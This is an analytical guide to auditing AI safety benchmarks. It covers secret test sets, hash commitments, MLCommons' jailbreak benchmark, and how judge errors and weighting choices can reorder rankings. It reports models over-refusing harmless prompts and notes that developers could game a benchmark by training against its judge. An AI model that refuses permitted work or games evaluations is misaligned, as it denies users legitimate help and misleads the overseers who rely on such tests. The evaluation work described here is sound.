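The best argument against keeping test prompts secret is that it can hinder critics more than developers. Anyone who tests a proprietary model through its endpoint sends the prompts to the developer, who may keep them. Wohnig and colleagues accept that prompts can leak this way and reach a later model from the same company. But an outside researcher who suspects that a tenth of the "harmful" prompts are harmless cannot check. The publisher alone decides what goes into the test, and if it makes a mistake or favours somebody, readers see only the resulting scores.

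MLCommons tested only open-weight models in its Jailbreak Benchmark, which limited the leak of test prompts by letting it control who could keep them. The ranking therefore includes no proprietary models.

Neither argument applies to everything in a release. The case for secrecy is strong for working jailbreaks and responses that contain weapons information, but weak for settings, run dates and the wording of the scoring rule, which would barely help an attacker. A publisher that withholds all of these on safety grounds should have to explain why.

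### Compromises between open and hidden

AILuminate has a practice set, which developers use to look for faults in their models, and a hidden official set, which MLCommons uses to grade those models. The first English version had 12,000 prompts in each set, with 1,000 for each of twelve hazard categories. Every supported language now has more than 24,000 prompts in total. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

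MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, which makes overfitting measurable. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 5% of prompts. With 12,000 prompts in each set, the difference between its two measured rates has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 12,000), or about 0.28 percentage points. If the model does better on the practice set by more than about 0.6 points, luck is an unlikely explanation and training on the practice prompts is a likely one. (The margin should be somewhat wider in practice, because some prompts are variants of others and a model will tend to fail on them together.)

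Outsiders can't run this check, however, because it requires the official prompts and the same judge, and MLCommons keeps both confidential. It hides the judge because a developer could use it to block every response that the judge would mark as unsafe. The model would then get a perfect score while still giving any unsafe responses that the judge misses.

It isn't clear how much of the practice set is public. Ghosh and colleagues wrote that MLCommons had released a tenth of it and would supply the rest on request, while Maple and colleagues call the whole set public. Developers can obtain the full set either way, and the Jailbreak Benchmark takes all 264 of its starting prompts from it. A model trained on the practice set might do well on the plain prompts but not on the disguised versions, and the benchmark would then exaggerate the effect of the jailbreaks. MLCommons plans to draw on the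 official set in future.

Releasing a sample is simpler, and Scale AI does this with FORTRESS. Readers can judge the style and difficulty of the whole suite from a sample only if the publisher picked it at random, because hand-picked prompts may be the publisher's best.

A publisher can also release prompts once it has permanently stopped scoring models with them. Wohnig and colleagues propose doing this with a fixed share of the prompts in every round. Readers could eventually inspect every prompt, though perhaps long after choosing a model. Scores from different rounds would also be harder to compare because the prompts would differ. Wohnig and colleagues consider a test fairest if the publisher writes it before the models come out, runs all of them on it at the same time and then discards it, but they concede that this would be extremely demanding for the prompt writers.

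Retiring prompts before publishing them works well for harmless prompts that test over-refusal, but it does little to make jailbreaks safe to publish, because they can remain useful to attackers after they are dropped from a benchmark.

### How a hash proves that nobody changed the test

When a test set is hidden, readers have to trust that the publisher didn't change it after seeing the results, for example by dropping the 50 prompts on which a sponsor's model did worst. A cryptographic hash can rule this out without revealing the prompts.

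A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit string, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and finding a pair by trial and error would take around 2^128 attempts.

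The publisher uses the hash as follows:

1. It puts the prompts and the scoring rule into one file and computes the file's hash.
2. Before testing any model, it publishes the hash somewhere that fixes the date, such as another organisation's archive.
3. It runs the tests and publishes the scores, keeping the file secret.
4. When it retires the test, it releases the file.
5. Anyone can now compute the hash of the released file and compare it with the published one. If the two match, this is the file that the publisher had before testing began.

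Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a benchmark run by a community of contributors. Each contributor commits to a test and its scoring function in advance. While the test is still in use, reviewers see small random portions of it as images that they can't copy. A public source of randomness picks the portions, so the contributor can't prepare for the inspection. PeerBench exists as a prototype, but Wohnig and colleagues argue for the design without testing whether it works.

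For inspections of this kind, the publisher can hash each prompt separately, because checking a single hash of the whole file requires the whole file. Adding a random string to each prompt before hashing prevents anyone from confirming a guess at a short prompt by hashing the guess. Inspections can still miss cheating. If a publisher swapped 20 of 1,000 prompts after committing to them, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of the 20 about two times in three, while releasing the full file would expose all 20.

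A matching hash doesn't prove that the prompts were good or fair to every model. It also doesn't prove that the publisher used the file, since they could have committed to one set of prompts and tested the models on another, or invented the responses. Hashing the raw outputs as well would show when they existed, but not that a model produced them. A hash also can't show who else had a copy of the test, so a publisher could commit to one that it had already sent to a favoured developer.

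A publisher could also cheat by publishing hashes of ten different test suites, running them all and releasing only the one that gave the result it wanted. To rule this out, the publisher should number its hashes in a public list and explain why it never released any of the suites it held back.

### Openness about procedures

Much of what a hash can't prove depends on how the publisher runs the test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that publishers should protect the live prompts but disclose who governs the benchmark, how they produce the test items, how they choose the experts who write them, how they check for contamination and when they retire old items.

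Their argument rests on a simple economic model. They assume that an item's power to tell good AI models from bad ones is φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the leading models. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, because an item that every model passes or fails can't separate them. The exposure z runs from 0 for an unknown item to 1 for an item that developers can fully predict, which can't separate models at all.

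The validity of the whole benchmark, B, changes over time according to B(t+1) = (1 − δ)B(t) + A. The decay rate, δ, rises with exposure, and the renewal term, A, rises with investment, access to experts and accountability. Publishing live items therefore lowers validity by increasing exposure, while publishing procedures raises it by increasing accountability.

This result follows directly from the model's assumption that accountability depends on open procedures and independence from the companies under test, but not on whether anyone can read the prompts. Under that assumption, an outsider who reads the prompts and finds that some are broken adds nothing to validity, which seems wrong. The model gives a good reason to publish procedures but doesn't show how many prompts to hide.

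The paper's data aren't relevant to transparency either. They are pay records from micro1, a company that supplies professionals to train and evaluate AI. Esposito and Zhang use them to argue that good evaluators are scarce and need more funding, which would presumably benefit micro1.

Esposito and Zhang's practical proposals are still useful for judging a hidden test. When a company relies on a benchmark to show that it complies with regulations, they want the company to disclose how difficult the items are, whether anyone has tested for contamination, who wrote the hardest items and how they were paid, and when the benchmark was last substantially updated. A safety publisher could disclose all of this without revealing any prompts.

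### What MLCommons withholds, and who may see it

The disclosure rules that Maple and colleagues set out for the Jailbreak Benchmark follow a similar approach. MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged the material by the worst harm it could realistically do. For each hazard it considered, among other things, whether the content had any lawful use and whether attackers were short of information or of physical materials. It then divided the material like this:

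| Material | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and attacks | Categories of attack, and how MLCommons selected prompts | Names of the attacks, finished attack prompts, attack code |
| Judge | Stages of judging, scoring rule, measured error rates | Component models, their instructions, thresholds, rules for combining verdicts |
| Results | Each model's overall grades and its change under attack; results by hazard and by attack category, averaged over all models | Each model's results by hazard and by attack category |
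| Records | Names of the models tested | Responses, human labels, scoring records, timestamps |

For buyers, the most important missing results are each model's scores by hazard. A school, for example, can't tell from this benchmark which of the eight models best resists jailbreaks about self-harm. MLCommons does grade each system by hazard in AILuminate, but that benchmark has 1,000 prompts per hazard, while the Jailbreak Benchmark has 24 starting prompts per hazard. With 24, one unsafe response to a plain prompt changes the rate of unsafe responses for that hazard by more than four percentage points. Maple and colleagues also say they can't yet give a margin of error that includes the judge's mistakes, which are frequent.

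That is a fair reason to hold the figures back, but it is also a reason for caution about the overall grades, which MLCommons published and which come from the same judge. Maple and colleagues reply that grading every system against a common reference offsets part of the error.

MLCommons expects to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation later, because child-safety experts advised that publishing them would help organisations that fight such exploitation. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, it expects to publish at most averages across all the models.

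Before publication, MLCommons sent preliminary results and its disclosure plan to members of its working group and to outside experts. It gave developers 14 days' notice. A developer could decline publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

In the consultation, a member organisation that Maple and colleagues don't name proposed that MLCommons publish results by model and hazard only with margins of error, and MLCommons agreed. The rule is sensible. But companies that build models take part in MLCommons. One of the paper's contributors, for instance, works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are Google's. A reader can't tell whether one of these companies proposed a rule that keeps its own models' weak results out of the table.

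Controlled access should answer such doubts by letting outsiders examine the evidence and report back. Maple and colleagues write that authorised auditors and researchers can see it under controlled conditions, but they don't explain who grants authorisation, what qualifications an applicant needs or whether a known critic could get in. The only review of withheld material they report is a member organisation's review of the attack implementations. This may well have caught mistakes in the code, but it wasn't an outside review, and they mention no similar review of the judge or the responses.

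Maple and colleagues themselves argue that verification should rely on retained evidence and independent review, not only on developers' own claims. MLCommons has retained the evidence but has not yet reported an independent review of it. Any publisher that offers controlled access should name who approves applications, state the grounds for refusal and list completed reviews. It should also let reviewers publish criticism without its consent, as long as they leave out dangerous details.

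## Check how the responses were judged

Running AILuminate's 12,000 official English prompts on 20 models would produce 240,000 responses. Few publishers could pay people to read that many, so software does most of the judging. Its mistakes affect the scores and can favour one model over another.

### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword match, which counts a response as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I can't help with that". It takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same response, but it misses unsafe responses that open with a refusal.

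Human raters can follow the intention behind a rule as well as its wording, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. To check some automated judges for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid for labels on another 4,272.

A trained classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a language model trained further on labelled examples to sort responses into safe and unsafe. Those examples largely determine what it classifies as harmful, so a publisher that defines harm differently needs another classifier.

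A publisher can also use a general language model as the judge by giving it the scoring rule as an instruction. The publisher can then change the rule just by rewriting the instruction, though the model may not follow the new version. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they mostly kept applying their default standard of safety when given a different definition.

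A panel combines the verdicts of several models. According to Ghosh and colleagues, AILuminate uses a panel of models trained for the task, and people check the panel by rating a small share of the responses. Panels correct mistakes made by individual models, but not mistakes that most of the models share.

### What the scoring rule has to settle

Many responses neither refuse nor fully comply, and scoring rules differ in how they classify them. Schwinn and colleagues' raters used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. In the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, Maple and colleagues give each response separate scores from 0 to 2 for "legitimization", which is how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement", which is how much it helps somebody carry out the act. For most hazards, a response that scores 2 on either scale counts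 as unsafe.

Here is how these rules and a keyword match would probably treat four invented responses to a request for burglary instructions:

| Response | Keyword match | Five-point scale | Two MLCommons scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that", then full instructions | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| General facts about burglary with many caveats and no steps | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Willing instructions that wouldn't work | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
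| Gibberish | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |

The willing but useless response is unsafe on the five-point scale because the raters judged intent and compliance, so even malicious code that wouldn't run could count as harmful. The response is unsafe under the MLCommons rule because it treats burglary as a routine task. StrongREJECT, another scoring method, also considers how specific and convincing the help is. A company worried about embarrassing screenshots may care whether a model is willing to help, while a government worried about weapons should care more about whether the help is useful.

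Empty and confused responses should be counted separately. A model that can't understand a disguised request will rarely say anything harmful, but a more capable version might. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

The judge can also return verdicts that are unreadable. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which this happened with 4.6% of verdicts, which the main analysis left out. A publisher should say how it handled unreadable verdicts, since counting them all as safe would lower the unsafe-response rate.

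### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark as an experiment

The Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, shows how much can depend on the judge. Maple and colleagues sent its 264 prompts, covering eleven hazards, to eight open-weight systems, both in plain form and disguised by jailbreaks. They implemented twelve attacks but excluded one from the results because of a limitation in the judge, so one of their eight attack categories has no result.

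Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The rate for violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while the rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems. If every system supplied the same number of responses, it must have averaged about minus half a point for the five larger ones. Whether the attacks weakened the larger systems at all therefore depends on small differences, which judge errors could easily produce.

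A panel of language models judged the responses. Compared with human labels, the panel missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. MLCommons had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which tends to increase false alarms.

These error rates can't have applied to the benchmark run. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if all were safe, but the benchmark reported 18.65% as unsafe. On plain prompts about violent crime, the judge flagged only 3 of 192 responses.

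The most likely explanation is that the human-labelled responses were harder to judge than those in the run. The labelled responses came from only 15 prompts, combined with ten attacks and twelve systems. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They also acknowledge that the error may differ between systems, and grading against a common reference can't remove that difference.

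For the human labels, nine people independently rated the same 40 responses. Their reliability on the final verdict was 0.88, higher than MLCommons had expected. Reliability was lower for legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63), perhaps because different pairs of scores can lead to the same verdict. One person then labelled the other 819 responses alone. If that person was unusually strict about fictional violence, for example, the judge's measured error rates would include that strictness and nobody could detect it.

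Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, did better under attack than on plain prompts. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations that their results can't tell apart:

- The system recognised the jailbreak and refused because of it.
- The system couldn't decode or follow the disguised prompt, so it responded harmlessly.
- The judge couldn't decode a disguised response and missed the harm in it.

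Only the first would be good news for a buyer, and even then the system might refuse harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Chance may also have contributed, since a rate measured on 264 plain prompts can easily be off by two or three points.

The judge could also have produced the negative gaps by wrongly flagging safe responses to plain prompts. It first checks for a refusal, and a clear refusal gets 0 on both scales. A long, careful response to a plain prompt goes on to the later stages, where the judge may wrongly flag it. A system that discussed plain requests carefully but flatly refused disguised ones could appear safer under attack, even if all its responses were safe. MLCommons could check this with little work, because the judge flagged only about 234 plain-prompt responses across all eight systems.

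### How judge errors can reverse an order

Let p be the true share of unsafe responses, s the share of unsafe responses that the judge detects, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The observed unsafe-response rate is then

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose the judge detects 90% of unsafe responses from each of two models. Model A writes long explanations that often look harmful, so the judge wrongly flags 5% of its safe responses. Model B refuses briefly, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its safe responses.

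| | True unsafe rate | False-alarm rate | Observed unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 5% | 0.9 × 2% + 5% × 98% = 6.7% |
| Model B | 4% | 1% | 0.9 × 4% + 1% × 96% = 4.6% |

Model B looks safer although it gives unsafe responses twice as often. Nearly all the responses are safe, so even a small rate of false alarms adds more to the score than the real failures do. Using more prompts would make the scores more precise but would not correct this error.

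Rearranging the equation gives a correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

For model A this gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2%, and for model B (4.56 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to models used as judges, and adds a confidence interval and a way to divide the human-labelled sample that narrows the interval.

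The correction needs human labels for each model. If a publisher estimates one false-alarm rate for both models and gets the average, 3%, the corrected rates are 4.3% for A and 1.8% for B. The order is still wrong, and B looks even safer relative to A than before the correction.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. In one of two subjects, using the same error rates for two models gave a confident estimate that one was less accurate than the other when it was in fact more accurate.

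The judge must also be clearly better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires only that s be greater than f, but in practice the difference should be large because the formula divides by it. If s − f is only 0.1, an error of one percentage point in f changes the corrected rate by about ten points.

The labelled responses must also resemble those in the actual test. With MLCommons' published error rates, the formula gives an unsafe-response rate under attack of minus 42%.

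An observed failure rate of 0% may mean that the model is safe, or that the judge can't recognise the way it fails. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a reader who knows only the 0% can't put any limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

### How well judges agree with people and with each other

The evidence on judges' accuracy is mixed. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 responses that people had labelled for HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. By majority vote, the labellers had rated about 45% of the responses harmful. HarmBench's own trained classifier found 97% of the harmful responses, but 16% of the responses it flagged were not harmful. The other three judges, all small general-purpose models, found 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful responses.

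Based on these figures, the classifier would label 53% of the same 596 responses unsafe, while the worst general model would label 3% unsafe. Gao used small models and didn't tune their instructions, so a large current model would probably do much better. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's makers had collected these responses to validate it.

Schwinn and colleagues tested the same classifier and three other trained judges on harder material. They sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, first without any attack and then with several attacks. On a set balanced so that guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B when no attack was used. They describe judges in such tests as little better than chance.

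That description is too strong for whole test runs. People labelled only responses that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals, and any judge looks worse without the easy cases. The result still matters for rankings, because contested responses often decide which of two similar models comes first.

Other studies found judges about as reliable as people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled 90 responses, two per response, and agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), which used 80 samples, two judge models' severity scores for final responses correlated at 0.82 with human scores, while the people's scores correlated at 0.78 with each other. Both samples are small, and the EUDAIMONIA raters were asked whether a response broke one particular rule, which is a narrower question than whether it is safe.

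AI judges disagree more on some subjects than on others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six general models judge the same responses to 300 queries about regulated advice and automated decisions, and to 56 about violence and similar harms. The judges agreed more on violence. On the advice queries, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most responses unsafe on the grounds that such advice was inappropriate for an AI model, while other judges accepted them. A bank choosing a customer chatbot should therefore check carefully which judge a ranking used.

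Adding judges doesn't necessarily make verdicts more reliable. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) takes its main results from the majority vote of three judge models. All three agreed on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses, and pairs of them agreed on 36% to 53%. If each verdict had two possible values, flipping coins would produce three-way agreement 25% of the time and pairwise agreement 50% of the time.

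A panel can be wrong even when most of its judges agree. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which nearly all of the four judges agreed but contradicted the human labels. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) got better results from a panel by choosing judges that were less easily swayed by a response's style, but this didn't fully solve the problem. They also found that judges that agreed more closely with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to style.

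### Whether a different judge changes the order

Zhang's experiment is the most direct test of how a judge's instructions affect safety scores. Six models responded to 400 HarmBench requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response under twelve differently worded instructions that used the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's unsafe-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Results for copyright varied most, by 39.6 points, and those for harassment didn't change.

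The order of the models changed less than their rates. Zhang compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.89, which means two wordings disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 always ranked last.

The middle of the table was less stable. GLM-5 had a higher unsafe-response rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one wording (7.9% versus 5.8%) but a lower rate with another (15.0% versus 16.8%). A buyer could rely on this test to avoid the worst model, but not to choose between those two.

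When Zhang divided the wordings among three judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs. This doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model, because one judge, GLM-5, received all the wordings that had also produced high rates with Claude. Zhang also had no human labels, so nobody knows which wording was the most accurate.

Changing the judge affects a safety ranking most when the models' scores are close. *Style Over Substance* (2026) compared judges on jailbreak responses from four older models, and depending on the judge, the safest was Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Most of the judges rated 93% to 100% of every model's responses unsafe, so the models' scores differed little. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the responses, the "safest" model stayed the same in only 39% to 85% of samples for six of seven language-model judges. A keyword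 judge reached 93%, but this consistency doesn't make it more accurate.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how models understand and respond to physical risks, found much smaller effects. The researchers kept the responses of five models and changed only the judge, from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 5 and then Gemini 3.7 Flash. No score moved by more than 1.5 percentage points, and on one of the two tracks, three closely placed models changed order. The judges had reference answers and fixed criteria for each field, which probably left them less room to disagree than a broad question about safety would.

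### When a ranked developer made the judge

Some rankings use a judge from a company whose models are being ranked. This matters even if the company doesn't cheat, because a judge and a chatbot trained under the same policy may have the same blind spots. The judge may then accept responses that a judge from another company would flag. This is plausible because Alloula and colleagues found that judges keep applying their own idea of safety. For example, if a developer trains its models to avoid financial advice, a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 might reward them for it and penalise a competitor whose advice was sound.

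The studies above show little sign of a large effect. In Zhang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its own responses and never ranked higher than third of six for safety. That is evidence against gross favouritism, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias, because without human labels nobody knows where Claude should have ranked.

EmbodiSafety allows a better comparison because several judges scored the same responses. Of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 5 gave Claude Opus 5.5 its lowest score on both tracks. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave Gemini 3.8 Flash its highest, which moved Gemini 3.8 Flash from third place to second on one track. But on that track, replacing the Claude judge with the Gemini judge raised the scores of Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol equally, by 2.5 points. The Gemini judge may simply have been more generous to certain kinds of response.

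To account for how generous a judge is in general, a fair test of self-preference should compare how much a developer's own model gains under that developer's judge with how much competing models gain under the same judge. In Fiedler's data, a Gemma judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from a Gemma model than when they came from a Qwen model, but a judge from another developer, Mistral, had nearly the same difficulty. Without that outside judge, the Gemma result could have been mistaken for an effect of judging a model from the same family.

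Maple and colleagues excluded every model in their judge panel from the ranking, so no model graded itself. The ranking could still include other models from the judges' developers, and readers can't check whether it does because the panel is secret. A publisher that wants to show whether judges favor their own developer's models should have judges from at least two developers score all the responses, and publish the scores from each developer's judges separately.

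### How to re-judge a sample

Anyone with the raw outputs can check a ranking by having people judge some of them again. A buyer choosing between two models needs to sample outputs from only those two.

For each model, a reviewer can draw about 100 responses at random from those the judge flagged, or take all of them if there are fewer, and about 300 from those it passed. A simple random sample would waste effort, since 400 responses from a model with a 2% unsafe rate would contain only about eight unsafe ones.

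Reviewing the flagged responses is the quickest way to find an error like the one in the example of models A and B. If raters checked 100 flagged responses from each model, they would confirm about 27 of A's and 79 of B's as unsafe. Multiplying these shares by the observed rates gives 6.7% × 0.27 = 1.8% for A and 4.6% × 0.79 = 3.6% for B, with margins of roughly half a percentage point. These corrected rates reverse the published order, provided the judge didn't miss many more of A's unsafe responses than of B's.

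The passed responses are there to find those misses, and they take more work. If raters find nothing unsafe among 300, the true share could still be as high as 1%. To estimate the overall unsafe rate, add the two parts:

true rate = flagged share × share of flagged responses confirmed unsafe + passed share × share of passed responses found unsafe.

This avoids estimating s and f. Because the labels come from each model separately, it also avoids wrongly assuming that the judge treats all models alike.

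Two people should rate every response without seeing the model's name, the judge's verdict or each other's labels. The flagged and passed responses should be mixed so that raters can't guess which is which. Raters need the original prompt and the publisher's exact scoring rule, because if they apply a different rule, their disagreements with the judge will reflect a difference of opinion rather than an error. Schwinn and colleagues sensibly made their paid raters pass a quiz of ten labelled examples before starting. A third person can settle disagreements, but the original labels should be kept because they show how clear the rule was.

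Report the percentage agreement together with a statistic that allows for chance. For two raters the usual choice is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what the raters would reach if each kept their overall proportion of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts but assigned them at random. In EUDAIMONIA, 86.7% agreement between people and the judge corresponded to a kappa of 0.71, and agreement among the people themselves was within 0.05 of that. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for more than two raters.

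Percent agreement can be very misleading when nearly all responses are safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on the same advice responses in six languages. Command A's verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. It gave almost every response the same verdict, and the few exceptions were hardly consistent across languages. Kappa and alpha can also be unfairly low when the data are this lopsided, so it helps to publish the counts behind them.

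If the two people have a kappa below about 0.6, the scoring rule is probably too vague to support a ranking in that category, regardless of the judge's scores. If they agree well with each other but the judge's kappa with them is more than about 0.1 lower, the published rates are best treated as rough. These cut-offs are conventions or rules of thumb, and kappa from a small sample can miss them by chance.

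The most serious warning sign is that people confirm a clearly larger share of the judge's flags for one model than for another, because the judge is then treating the models differently. The order of those models is unreliable unless the gap between their published scores is large enough to remain after the correction.

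## Recompute the order of the models

Two people can accept every verdict in a safety test and still rank the models differently. They may count different things, weigh over-refusal differently, set different cutoffs for letter grades, or disagree about how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Readers can redo most of this arithmetic with a calculator, often from the published scores alone.

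### What the publisher counts

FORTRESS, Scale AI's benchmark of requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, scores responses using four to seven yes-or-no questions that experts wrote for each harmful prompt. For a prompt requesting a nerve-agent recipe, one question is whether the response gives quantities, and another is whether it lists the laboratory equipment. Scale AI has three models answer each question and uses the majority answer. A response's harm score is the percentage of questions answered yes, rather than a label of safe or unsafe. A model's average risk score is the mean harm score of all its responses, so lower is better.

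Evaluators can add up the same answers in other ways. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented models, each respond to 100 prompts, and each prompt contains five questions. Alder reveals one of the five details every time. Birch refuses 85 prompts and answers the other 15 in full.

| Measure | Alder | Birch | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk score | 20 | 15 | Birch |
| Responses with at least one yes | 100% | 15% | Birch |
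| Responses with five yeses | 0% | 15% | Alder |

For weapons, the last row probably matters most, because one detail out of five isn't enough to make a nerve agent. Anyone with the answers to the individual questions can compute all three rows.

An average also contains weights that may be unintended. According to Scale AI, the public part of FORTRESS has 65 prompts on explosives and 30 on biological weapons, so explosives count for more than twice as much. Each yes adds 25 points to a response's harm score if there are four questions, but about 14 if there are seven. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a later benchmark of similar design, has one to seven questions per prompt, so under the same averaging one yes could add from 14 to 100 points.

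Ranking models by how much their scores drop under attack can be misleading too. MLCommons calls this drop the "Resilience Gap". A model that responds acceptably to 95% of plain prompts and 85% of disguised ones has a gap of 10 points. Another that scores 70% and 68% has a gap of 2 points and would rank higher by this measure, although it is less safe on both kinds of prompt.

How a ranking treats empty responses can change which model comes first. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, calculates a model's expected harm by multiplying the share of requests it answers by the average severity of its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 3.5% of requests in writing and returned empty responses to another 19.5%. It had the lowest expected harm, at 58.3, when empty responses were counted as safe. Counting only written refusals raised its figure to 73.0, and GPT-5.5 then had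 the lowest, at 66.3. An empty response could come from a safety filter or a technical fault, and a publisher should report both figures if it can't tell which.

Capability tests have the same problem. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 came last of four models on every benchmark where it refused a noticeable share of the questions, and first once the researchers scored only the questions it answered. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, it refused 222 of 1,273. Leaving out the refused questions seems fair here, because the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that it refused or got wrong. If a model mainly refused hard questions, the same adjustment would inflate its score.

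### How weights decide the order

FORTRESS also gives every model an over-refusal score, the percentage of the benchmark's harmless prompts that the model refuses. The 2025 FORTRESS paper by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues covers models that are now old, but its scores are still a useful example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14.09 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, while OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 21.69 and an over-refusal score of 5.2. Claude gave less help with harmful requests than o1 did, but it refused more of the harmless ones.

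To combine the two scores, subtract each from 100 so that higher is better, then give safety a weight w between 0 and 1:

combined score = w × (100 − risk) + (1 − w) × (100 − over-refusal).

| Weight on safety | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | o1 |
| 0.686 | 83.5 | 83.5 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 81.6 | Claude |
| 1 | 85.9 | 78.3 | Claude |

The order flips at a weight of about 0.69. For any two models where one is safer and the other refuses less, the flip point is

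w = over-refusal gap / (over-refusal gap + risk gap),

which here is 16.6 / (16.6 + 7.6). Claude leads only for readers who would accept more than about 2.2 extra points of over-refusal to remove one point of risk. A publisher that reports a single combined score has made this decision for its readers. Artificial Analysis, for instance, gives refusals extra weight in its Safety Index.

Scale AI's own leaderboard ranks models by risk alone, equivalent to a weight of 1, and lists over-refusal beside it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first of its 26 models but would rank ninth with equal weights. The leaderboard also uses private prompts, and its scores differ a little from the paper's. Claude scores 12.96 for risk and 21.07 for over-refusal, and o1 scores 19.38 and 5.05, which moves the flip point to 0.71.

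Rules without weights also involve a choice. If a publisher ranks each model by the worse of its two results, Claude gets 78.2 and o1 gets 78.3, which is effectively a tie. If it excludes every model that refuses more than 10% of harmless prompts and ranks the rest by risk, Claude drops out of the table.

Publishing the safety and helpfulness scores separately lets readers choose their own weights. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) reports both for FORTRESS. With its standard system message, the model scored 67.0 for safety on the harmful prompts and 96.4 for helpfulness on the harmless ones. Those figures don't belong in Scale AI's table, though, because a different judge produced them.

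Weights matter just as much when a publisher combines different kinds of attack. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 proprietary models with single messages and with longer conversations. Anthropic's Claude models did best on single messages, with attack success rates in the low single digits, but their rates in conversations were 11% to 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but best in conversations, at about 8%. Either could rank first on a combined score, depending on how much weight each kind of attack gets.

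### A dashboard with adjustable scores

Some publishers let readers change the calculation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, which covers 18 models. The index groups 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI prioritises: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The index presents each item to the models in several reworded forms and in an invented deployment scenario. The scores leave out the original wording because models may have trained on it.

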